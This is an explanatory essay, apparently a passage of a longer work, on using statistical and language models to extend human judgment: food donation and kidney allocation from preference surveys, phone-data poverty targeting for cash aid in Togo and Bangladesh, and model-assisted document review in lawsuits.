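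AI may also make some of the checking cheaper, which would let organisers resolve far more than 5% of their questions. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the original data of 180 published studies. They failed to produce a usable estimate for 11 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of the others. Where human analysts had reanalysed the same studies, the models reached the original conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83%.

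A bet on whether a published analysis can be reproduced could therefore be settled quickly, if the data exist. SCORE's researchers found data for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. Bets on replication would still have to wait for new data, because rerunning an analysis on the original data can perfectly reproduce a mistaken finding.

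## Food donations and kidneys allocated by models of people's choices

Two research projects built models of people's choices, one for allocating donated food and one for donated kidneys. No later result can show whether a carload of bread should have gone to a shelter or a food pantry, whereas a replication can eventually show whether a forecast was right. The only standard for such a model is therefore what people would choose themselves. Both projects rely on people giving much the same answer if asked again.

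The food project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops call the charity when food is about to expire, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers could handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people affected to decide how to balance these two aims. The 23 participants were three charity staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors.

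### One model for each person

Each participant answered 40 to 50 random pairwise comparisons between two possible recipients. Eight factors described the choice, including the driving time, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients live, and the number of weeks since its last donation. The researchers then fitted a linear model to each person's answers. The model multiplies each factor by a coefficient and adds up the results to give the organisation a score. The chance that the person prefers B to A is

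P(B over A) = Φ(score of B − score of A)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as B pulls ahead. Suppose a volunteer's coefficients are −2 for driving time and 3 for poverty, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. Organisation A is close by (0.25) in a fairly well-off area (0.2), and B is further away (0.75) in a poor one (0.8). A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9, so the model gives the volunteer a 79% chance of choosing B. Because the model works from factors, it can also score an organisation that nobody has ever compared with another.

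Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that researchers could refit their models. Fifteen people then chose between their fitted model and their written rules without knowing which was which. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of their answers on 50 new comparisons, and the written rules matched 78%. Ten of the 15 chose the fitted model. For many of them it was also the one they had built last, which may account for part of its lead.

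One director of a recipient organisation kept his written rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. A member of the charity's staff had written rules that favoured poor areas, but the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, so her answers favoured short drives. She kept the fitted model because she found it more practical. In a contest like Deep Funding's, which scores entries only by how well they match people's comparisons, the fitted model would have won in both cases.

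### A vote among the models

For each new donation, every person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. On average, participants gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Lee and colleagues split each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes in 100 and each person from a recipient organisation had three.

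Suppose a pantry, a shelter and an after-school club are eligible for a donation, and the models within each group agree.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, shelter, club | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | Club, shelter, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, pantry, club | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 22 | 11 |
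| Total | 100 | | 111 | 130 | 59 |

The pantry has the most first places, but the shelter wins because no group ranks it last.

A known weakness of the Borda count is that an option with no chance of winning can change the winner. Suppose only the pantry and the shelter are eligible, and 60 of 100 votes favour the pantry. The pantry wins by 60 points to 40. If a club then becomes eligible, and the pantry's supporters rank it last while the shelter's supporters rank it second, the shelter wins by 140 points to 120, although every voter still has the same preference between the pantry and the shelter. The charity's database had 380 eligible recipients, and whoever decides which organisations stay on the list therefore has some influence over where the food goes.

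Lee and colleagues think participants have virtually no way to gain by answering strategically, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. That seems too strong for recipient organisations, since a pantry in a very poor area gains from a high coefficient on poverty in almost every decision. With three votes in 100, however, it wouldn't gain much.

### Replaying five months of donations

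The researchers tested the voting algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, the dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of donations from the dispatchers and about 20% from the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas served was 18.3% under the dispatchers and 21.6% under the algorithm, and the median distance was 6.15 miles under the dispatchers and 5.5 under the algorithm.

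These results are promising, but they probably make the algorithm look better than it is. In the replay, its first choice always accepted the food and a volunteer always delivered it. The researchers ruled out only recipients that didn't take that type of food or would close too soon. The dispatchers' record, however, may include second and third choices they made after someone said no.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the participants' views, because the researchers compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so spreading donations evenly is easy. Reaching poorer areas without longer drives is harder, but a simple formula with equal weights on need, distance and recent donations might have done that too.

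The researchers had built the software into the charity's record system, where it would show dispatchers the top 12 recipients with reasons and let them make the final choice. But participants tried it only on a researcher's laptop, and the researchers were still planning to use it in the field when the paper appeared. The people who eat the food had no vote; the charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on staff at recipient organisations to represent their interests.

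### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant, and sometimes several sets tie. For example, one patient might have type A blood and a type B donor, while two others each have type B blood and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of them, and the other has to wait.

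Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used a survey to break such ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should count. The most common answers were age, behaviour affecting health, and general health, although the question had mentioned age as an example. The researchers made eight patient profiles from these three factors: aged 30 or 70, a light or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and with or without skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of profiles, making 8,092 comparisons.

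A Bradley–Terry fit gave the healthy 30-year-old light drinker a score of 1, the same person with cancer in remission 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. The first two scores don't mean that one life is worth four times another, so Freedman and colleagues never let the scores outweigh an extra transplant. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, and then solves the problem again:

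maximise the total score of the matched patients, subject to at least Q transplants

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients, but the adapted one matched patients with the top-ranked profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom-ranked one. Almost all of the change affected patients who were already hard to match, such as those with blood type O. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the matches hardly changed. Rough scores are therefore good enough for breaking ties, because the order of the profiles matters far more than their exact scores.

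No exchange used these scores, and the researchers advised against using them. They first wanted doctors, patients and donors to be involved, and the survey to include more than two possible ages. Exchanges already set priorities, often through a committee that picks the numbers ad hoc, and the survey should be judged against that practice too.

### People who change their answers

People took the kidney survey only once, for seven minutes on average, so it could miss changes in their answers from one session to the next. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy choices and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves about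 24% of the time when asked twice.

People don't seem to have changed their answers mainly out of carelessness, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones. They changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. Some may have been indifferent, in which case switching was consistent with their principles, but it could still affect which patient gets the kidney.

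Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the question, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. The 20% is larger than it looks, because even someone answering at random would differ from their usual answer only 34% to 38% of the time. Each question came up six to ten times, and the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often. The 404 people were the one-third of attentive participants who kept coming back, and the rest may have been less consistent.

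Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session. In Boerstler's larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of different people agreed on 73%. These figures are weak evidence that people resemble themselves only slightly more than they resemble strangers, because sixty answers are too few to recover even a perfectly stable rule. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of the same participant's sessions agreed on only 89% of comparisons, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from the fitting.

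Keswani and colleagues split people at the median by how stable their answers were and, separately, by how stable their fitted models were. Models of individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. For the less stable people, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since the training session.

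Unstable answers do less damage to a large pooled survey. Suppose 60% of people usually favour patient A, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The survey will show about 57% for A. The gap is smaller, but the order is the same, and the order is what mattered in the kidney simulations. In the food project, by contrast, one staff member who changes their mind can move 15 votes in 100.

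### Choosing questions when views are unsettled

Active learning favors questions about cases where the model's predictions are least certain, and in moral questions those are often the close calls on which people waver most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with known preferences and tested two active-learning methods against random questioning, using up to 50 comparisons.

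Some simulated people changed their preferences partway through. When five features described each case, the better active learner recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 questions, even if the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learners often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to refine an estimate of preferences the person no longer had.

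The better learner kept its advantage if people had fixed preferences and only sometimes made mistakes in their answers. Active learning usually gave no benefit when the preferences themselves varied from one question to the next.

These were simulated people, and a complete change of values halfway through a survey is more extreme than anything in the kidney experiments. In Keswani and colleagues' data, a longer gap between sessions was only weakly associated with less agreement between a person's models (correlation −0.12). Active learning is therefore probably safe when there are few features, particularly if the organisers mix in some random questions as a check.

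### Reasoning that a linear model misses

A linear model can fail to fit a person's choices even when those choices are consistent. Suppose someone thinks a patient's first child matters a great deal and further children matter little. She prefers a patient with one child to a childless patient who has waited two years longer. She also prefers a patient with two children to one with three if the patient with two has waited a year longer. In a linear model, her first answer means that a child counts for more than two years of waiting, and her second means that a child counts for less than one year, so no coefficients fit both answers.

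People do seem to reason this way. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) drew on interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) turned decision rules from those interviews into models. The rules include thresholds, diminishing returns and tallying (counting how many factors favour each patient). The models predicted choices accurately and showed more about how people made them than standard models did. In the simulations of active learning, choosing questions carefully also helped little when the person's way of deciding was very different from the model's.

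In the food project, one volunteer's fitted model matched only 56% of her answers, barely better than chance, while her written rules matched 80%. Participants often wrote rules with steps, which a linear model can't reproduce. Lee and colleagues also tried more flexible models, neural networks and decision trees, but these were less accurate than the linear models, perhaps because each person had supplied so few answers.

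A language model could in principle handle such rules, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers, and in every group it made more errors than the small models of individuals. GPT-2 is very old and had to learn one policy for 404 people who disagreed, so this result is weak evidence about what a current model could do for one person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models prioritised patients' attributes very differently from people. The models also rarely expressed indecision, unlike people, which would hide the close calls that an organisation most needs to refer back to its evaluators.

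Asking a language model to explain its choices may not reveal how it makes them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which studies how models judge a patient's responsibility for an illness and then allocate care, cites evidence that the moral positions models state can differ from the decisions they make. By contrast, a linear model's coefficients fully describe how it reaches a decision, and anyone can check them.

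### Whether a fitted model freezes unsettled views

The designers of the food project thought this openness was one of its main benefits. When staff compared their models, they found that some models favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but several volunteers' models showed otherwise. Participants said that taking part made the algorithm fairer, and many said it made them more sympathetic to the charity. They said this to the researchers who had built the system with them, so they may have been generous. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff's models gave to poverty and access to food.

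The objection is that people were still working out what they thought. Another volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing his rules that size shouldn't matter. A model fitted to his first session would have kept a preference he had since rejected. He could refit his model, but eight of the 23 participants left after the first or second session, and their models were still used to vote. Under the project's division of votes, those eight models accounted for about a fifth of the total.

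How serious this is depends on why people change their answers. If the changes are noise, a fixed model is an improvement, because it averages over a person's good and bad days and treats similar donations alike, which a tired dispatcher may not. If people have learned something, the fixed model is out of date. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer factors. Their choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what mattered or were tired. In the first case a model should follow their later answers, and in the second it should follow the earlier ones.

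Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions can help organisers tell noise from changes of mind. Suppose people contradict themselves 15% of the time within an hour and 25% of the time over two weeks. The first figure is mostly noise, and the extra 10 percentage points suggest that something changed between sessions. The order of the answers also matters. Someone who picks patient A five times and then patient B five times has the same stability score as someone who alternates, but only the first looks like a person who has changed their mind. The repeats take up a moderate share of each session, 12 of the 60 questions in Boerstler's larger study.

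Repeating a question a few times gives little information about any one person. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a 76% chance of answering a question the same way twice, and a 22% chance of answering it the same way ten times in a row. Repetition also can't detect a mistake that a person makes every time. If survey participants overestimate the danger of skin cancer in remission, they will give those patients lower priority in every session, even though a doctor could quickly correct the mistake.

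## Cash aid in Togo and a survey extended to millions of phone users

The food and kidney projects extended people's opinions about who should come first. In Togo the government had already decided to put the poorest people in the poorest places first, but it didn't know who they were. So interviewers measured poverty by asking people about their households and possessions, rather than about who deserved help. This is still a test of extrapolation, on a far larger scale than the earlier ones, because a model used about 9,000 interviews to score more than 5 million phone numbers. The scores are also easier to check than a kidney allocation, since researchers can interview more people and compare the results.

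### From interviews to payments

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when Covid lockdowns stopped many people from working. It first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, who had given an informal occupation when they registered to vote. The government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, then wanted to reach the rural poor. But the government had no register of household incomes, and the last census, from 2011, hadn't recorded wealth.

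*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped find recipients of cash aid in Togo. A wealth map made from satellite images identified the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. In September 2020 the national statistics institute called a sample of phone users who appeared to live in those cantons. About 35% of the numbers led to a full interview of around 40 minutes. The researchers reweighted the 8,915 usable interviews to account for people who hadn't answered.

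A phone call was too short to measure consumption, the value of everything a household eats, buys and uses. Interviewers had measured it in an earlier survey of 6,171 households, spending about three hours on each. From that survey the researchers built a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from 12 facts about a household's members and possessions. They applied the formula to the answers from the phone survey, then trained a model to predict the resulting estimates from phone records. The records show when, where and for how long people call, how many contacts they have, and how they use mobile money. The model scored every active number in the country. Of the people who registered from the 100 cantons, the programme paid those with the lowest scores roughly $10 every two weeks. GiveDirectly says the programme paid over 138,500 people in total.

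The phone model was trained to approximate a formula, which was itself built to approximate the results of long interviews. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17%. The evaluation in the 100 cantons could therefore show how well phone records reproduced the formula's results, which is weaker evidence of who consumed the least than a direct comparison with consumption would be.

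### How many of the poorest the model found

The rural programme had enough money for 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues measured how many of the poorest 29% each rule would miss. For the 100 cantons, they used the formula to decide who was poor. They also simulated a national programme and used measured consumption for the 4,171 households they could match to phone records.

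| Rule | Poorest people missed, 100 cantons | Poorest people missed, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

Choosing people at random would miss about 71% of those the aid was meant to reach. The phone model was the best rule available for the 100 cantons, though it still missed more than half of them. In a national programme, paying farm workers first would have done about as well without any phone records. The proxy means test did much better, but Togo couldn't use it because nobody had collected the 12 facts it required for every household.

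Many of the mistaken payments still went to poor people. By the formula's estimates, 76% of those surveyed lived on less than $1.90 a day, so the model's task was mostly to separate the very poor from the poor.

### People with no phone or no records

Everyone in the September survey had a phone, so the survey could not show how the programme treated people without one. Weighting can't correct for this, because people without phones had no chance of being selected. They were probably also poorer. In the earlier face-to-face survey, households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for households that gave none, although some of the latter may have had a phone but not shared the number.

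In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues checked the model for bias and found that it wasn't systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women. But they could check only households with phone records, so the test didn't cover women the phone requirement had already excluded.

The model also couldn't score some people who had phones, because about 27% of the SIM cards that people registered with had made no call or text in the months it covered. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four tries on average.

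These losses mattered more than the model's errors. The model identified 61% of the poorest people who registered. If the poorest registered at the same rate as everyone else, the programme would have reached about 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61, or 18%, of the poorest voters, and fewer after excluding SIM cards with no records. A perfect model would have raised that only to 29%, so helping more people to register could have done more good than improving the predictions.

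### Old models and old records

The model also needed recent data. When Aiken and colleagues scored people from the 2020 survey with a model trained on the 2018–19 survey, the share of payments going to the poorest 29% fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. That is most of the phone model's 8-point advantage over choosing the poorest prefectures. Using old phone records also left 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey without a score, because they hadn't been on the network in 2019.

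Accuracy can fall because the model or its input data is out of date. Suppose a proxy means test treats owning a motorcycle as a sign of wealth. A family's record becomes outdated if the family sells its motorcycle after registering with the government, and the formula becomes outdated if motorcycles get so cheap that poor families own them.

A new survey can separate the harm done by an old formula from the harm done by old records. Interviewers measure the current consumption and possessions of a random sample of registered households. Analysts fit a new formula to some of these households. They use the rest to test the old formula with current answers, which shows the first harm, and the new formula with old records, which shows the second.

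Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, made these comparisons with surveys that had returned to the same households over several years. They studied proxy means tests, not phone models. When governments updated neither the formula nor the records, the error rate rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. A longer draft by Aiken and colleagues, covering six countries, gives separate yearly rates for a programme that pays the poorest 30%. After five years they imply roughly these increases in the share of poor households missed:

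| | Current records | Five-year-old records |
|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 0 | 9 points |
| Five-year-old formula | 3 points | 8.5 points |

Old records did about three times as much damage as an old formula. Updating only the formula would gain little or nothing, probably because an old formula suits records from the same period. A survey to refit the formula typically costs $1.3 million, far less than the roughly $31 million it costs to revisit every registered household. Governments tend to wait five to eight years between updates, but the researchers recommend updating every one to three years for most programmes.

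Phone records have an advantage here because phone companies collect new ones all the time, so only the survey needs repeating. But retraining may not always help. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed 505 phone users in Haiti and found that the correlation between a model's predictions and people's wealth fell from 0.44 in 2018 to 0.37 in a follow-up survey in 2021. They attribute the fall to the model's age, but a model trained on the later data reached only 0.32. This comparison may favor the old model, which had been trained on the same people. Even so, wealth may have become harder to predict from calls and texts, perhaps because people had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, whose messages the records don't cover.

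An up-to-date model can still miss recent hardship. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) found in surveys that cash payments in Togo changed food security, mental health and how people rated their own economic position, but estimates from phone data did not show similar effects. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), correlations between predictions and survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Phone records are therefore better for finding people who have been poor for years than people who have just lost their income, but Novissi was created in response to sudden losses of income.

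A better questionnaire may improve estimates based on surveys. Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026) found in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* that adding questions about things that change quickly can restore accuracy after a shock, and that adding them matters more than using a more complex model.

### Changing phone use to suit the model

Once people know that their phone use affects their payments, they may change it. How much they change it depends on how hard that is, as with inflating a price in Deep Funding's market. In their Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues measured this difficulty using an app that recorded how people used their phones. In some weeks, they paid participants to change one habit, for instance by offering 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening.

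The researchers assumed that each further change is harder than the last, so that changing a habit by d units costs ½cd², where c is larger for habits that are harder to change. If a model pays β for each unit, a person gains most by choosing

d = β / c

The 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues puts c at about 0.035 cents for texts sent and 0.48 cents for calls made. If a model paid one cent per text or call, a typical person would therefore send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls.

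An ordinary linear model ignores this response. It chooses its weights to fit the way people behave when nothing is at stake. The researchers' alternative chooses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With one habit, it looks for the α and β that minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the quantity to predict, such as income, x is the person's usual behaviour, and β/c is the expected change. This shifts weight away from habits that are easy to fake, even if they are the best predictors in the original data.

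To compare the models, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners, and showed some of them the exact formula. They report that disclosing the formula reduced performance by 23% for the ordinary model and by 9.3% for the model built to expect manipulation. The 9.3% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1% to 18%, but the result suggests that an organisation could publish its rule without making it useless.

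Togo's model was harder to game than these formulas because it combined hundreds of statistics in a complicated way. People also had little opportunity to adapt, because the phone records ended in September 2020, before rural registration opened in November. They would have more opportunity in a programme that kept running. Someone who guessed that poor people make fewer calls could make fewer calls, or use a second SIM card for most of their calls.

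A new random survey would help to detect gaming, because gaming changes how phone use relates to poverty and so makes the old model less accurate. But people can also adjust their answers to interviewers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Organisers should therefore keep the interviews that test a model separate from decisions about who gets paid, and tell respondents that their answers won't affect payments.

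### Bangladesh and the cost of better information

GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh later used phone scores to choose 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar to receive about $300 each. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared the scores with a proxy means test and with the choices of local residents, who met in groups of 12 to 25 to pick the poorest fifth of their neighbours. When checked against consumption measured in about 5,000 households, the phone model was more accurate than the residents but substantially less accurate than the proxy means test. GiveDirectly's claim that phone targeting matched survey-based methods is true only of simpler ones, such as a ten-question scorecard.

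The residents' result depends on treating consumption as the right standard. Their meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers. If the residents thought a widow needed help more than an equally poor couple did, the study counted their judgment as an error. A government could instead train a model on the residents' rankings, but it would then be extending opinions about need, with the same disagreement and instability found in the kidney surveys.

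Phone targeting can still be the better choice when money is short. If surveying a household for a proxy means test costs $5, screening a million households would use half of a $10 million budget but only 2.5% of a $200 million one. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone targeting would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

The method needs relatively few interviews. In the four-country study, accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews and more slowly up to at least 4,500. Accuracy also depends on the population covered. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, models were 20% to 70% more accurate across each whole country than within only its towns or only its villages, partly because it is easy to tell a city dweller from a farmer. A government that tests a model nationally and then uses it to choose among poor villagers should expect worse results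 than in the test.

Malawi faces a similar difficulty in its cities, where GiveDirectly is working with the government to use phone data to fill gaps in the urban register of households. In the four-country study, the predictions of the model for Malawi's five largest cities had a correlation of 0.42 with household assets, although it was trained on more interviews than any of the other models.

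## Document review in lawsuits and tests for what was missed

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, which must search its files and hand over the relevant ones, except those protected by legal privilege. The files may hold a million emails and reports, far more than lawyers can afford to read. People therefore judge a small share of the documents and a model scores the rest, much as in Togo, though here the scores determine what the other side sees rather than who gets paid. Lawyers have used such models for more than a decade and have developed formal tests of what the models miss.

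In continuous active learning, lawyers start with a keyword search and judge some of the documents it finds. A model trains on those judgments and scores every document in the collection by how likely it is to be relevant. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents that nobody has judged yet, the model retrains on all the judgments, and the cycle repeats. Relevant documents become rarer as the review moves down the ranking, and at some point the lawyers stop and discard the rest unread. This method selects the documents most likely to be relevant because reviewers want to find those anyway, whereas active learning in the surveys of moral preferences favoured cases where the model's predictions were uncertain.

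### Whether to train on a random sample

Many lawyers once believed that the training documents had to be a random sample. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) tested this by simulating eight review tasks. The collections held between 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.9% were relevant. Software stood in for the reviewer by replaying judgments from earlier reviews. The table shows how many documents (in thousands, including the training documents) the simulated reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones.

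| Task | 201 | 202 | 203 | 207 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous active learning | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Random training | 56 | 26 | 99 | 35 | 85 | 20 | 7 | 37 |

Random training required more reading every time, typically almost three times as much. These figures understate the difference, because Cormack and Grossman used whichever size of training set turned out best for random training. With 2,000 training documents, task 201 would have required reading 284,000 documents instead of 56,000.

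Supporters of training on random samples, including Schieneman and Gricks in a 2013 article, worried that hand-picked examples would bias the model against whole classes of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples can cause the same bias. Suppose a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents will include about 100 spreadsheets. There is a 37% chance that none of those spreadsheets is relevant, in which case the model may learn to ignore spreadsheets.

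Their simulations support the reply. When active learning started from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search, it did nearly as well in seven tasks. But in task 203, the random documents included only two relevant ones, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. A poor keyword search did much less harm. In task C, a list of 46 search terms found only 26% of the relevant documents, but active learning that started from it still found 75% after 4,000 documents.

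Gricks later accepted that the study had established the advantages of continuous active learning, a method Cormack had helped to develop. The worry about bias is harder to settle. For tasks A to D, the answer key was the set of documents that lawyers had handed over, so any kind of document they had overlooked counted as irrelevant. Active learning had a larger lead on the other four tasks, which had answer keys based on random samples. But a method can find 75% of the relevant documents overall and still miss most of one rare kind.

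### Estimating what the review missed

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it marks as relevant that actually are. To estimate recall, lawyers need to know how many relevant documents they discarded. They usually estimate this with an elusion test, in which people judge a random sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

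Suppose a review of about a million documents finds 40,000 relevant ones and discards 950,000 unread. Lawyers sample 2,000 of the discards and find 10 relevant documents. Then

missed documents ≈ 950,000 × 10/2,000 = 4,750

recall ≈ 40,000 / (40,000 + 4,750) = 89%

Finding ten relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a true elusion rate from about 0.24% to 0.92%. The review may therefore have missed between 2,300 and 8,700 relevant documents, so the 95% range for recall is roughly 82% to 95%.

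A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. In this example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 28,500 missed documents and a recall of only 58%. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a party that discards every document unread has an elusion rate of 1%.

### Testing until the review passes

Lawyers often test a sample of the discarded documents when a review seems finished. If the test fails, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that eventually passing the test doesn't provide the usual guarantee, because the process is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the review look better than it is.

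Suppose a review passes if a random sample of 300 discards contains no relevant documents. If 1% of the discards are relevant, the review has about a 5% chance of passing. If lawyers respond to each failure by reviewing more documents and testing a new sample, but the extra review barely reduces that 1%, the chance of passing at least once in ten tries is about 40%. Lawyers who then report only the test that passed claim 95% confidence that they don't have.

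Lewis and colleagues offer a rule that lets lawyers check as often as they like. Before the review starts, someone draws documents at random until the sample contains r relevant ones, and different people conduct the main review. The review stops when it has found j of the r. For a target of 80% recall with 95% confidence, j is the smallest number for which

P(at least j of the r found, if recall is 80%) ≤ 5%

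If the sample contains 14 relevant documents, the review must find all of them, because a review with 80% recall would do so only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). With 50 it must find 45, and with 457 it must find 380. A lawyer who stopped after finding 80% of the relevant documents in the sample, such as 40 out of 50, would stop too early for the guarantee.

Under this rule, frequent checking does not make the review more likely to stop too soon, because the number found can only rise. If it is still below j when the review reaches 80% recall, it was below j at every earlier check, so none of those checks could have stopped the review.

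Building the sample can require reading many documents. If 4% of documents are relevant, finding 50 takes about 1,250 random documents, but one of Lewis and colleagues' test collections had about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one, so finding 50 would take more than 20,000. A sample that is too small can lead to even more reading, because the review must then find every relevant document in it, including any the model ranks near the bottom. In one simulation with a sample of 14, the worst of 100 runs went through about 152,000 of the collection's 161,000 documents before stopping. One irrelevant document that someone had wrongly marked as relevant could have the same effect.

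### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge documents from written instructions, without training examples from the case. In a 2026 study, the law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool, Relativity's aiR, with a 24-person team using active learning on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 without knowing the tool's answers, and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that the language model found 88% of those and the team found 64%. The model had lower precision (29% against 39%) but needed only 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team.

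In an earlier test on 1,600 documents from a real case, described by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, generative AI had 89% recall and 85% precision against the original human coding. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 23 respondents priced review both by language models and by lawyers working on site, and 18 of them put the models in a lower price band per document.

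The gap between 88% and 64% reflects human reviewers' rejections, so it doesn't show that language models rank documents better than active learning does. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and found that active learning had shown the team 97% of the documents the expert judged relevant, but the team rejected about a third of them. Reaching 97% was fairly easy, because the team read about three-quarters of the collection. If the same reviewers had also made the final decision on the language model's choices, its recall would have been 59.5%.

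Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of model on 2,000 of the reviewers' judgments and used it to classify the remaining documents, and it roughly matched the language model. At the team's pace, 2,000 judgments would take about 50 to 65 hours, so the language model might still save labour. However, Relativity wouldn't tell them what additional use of its tool costs.

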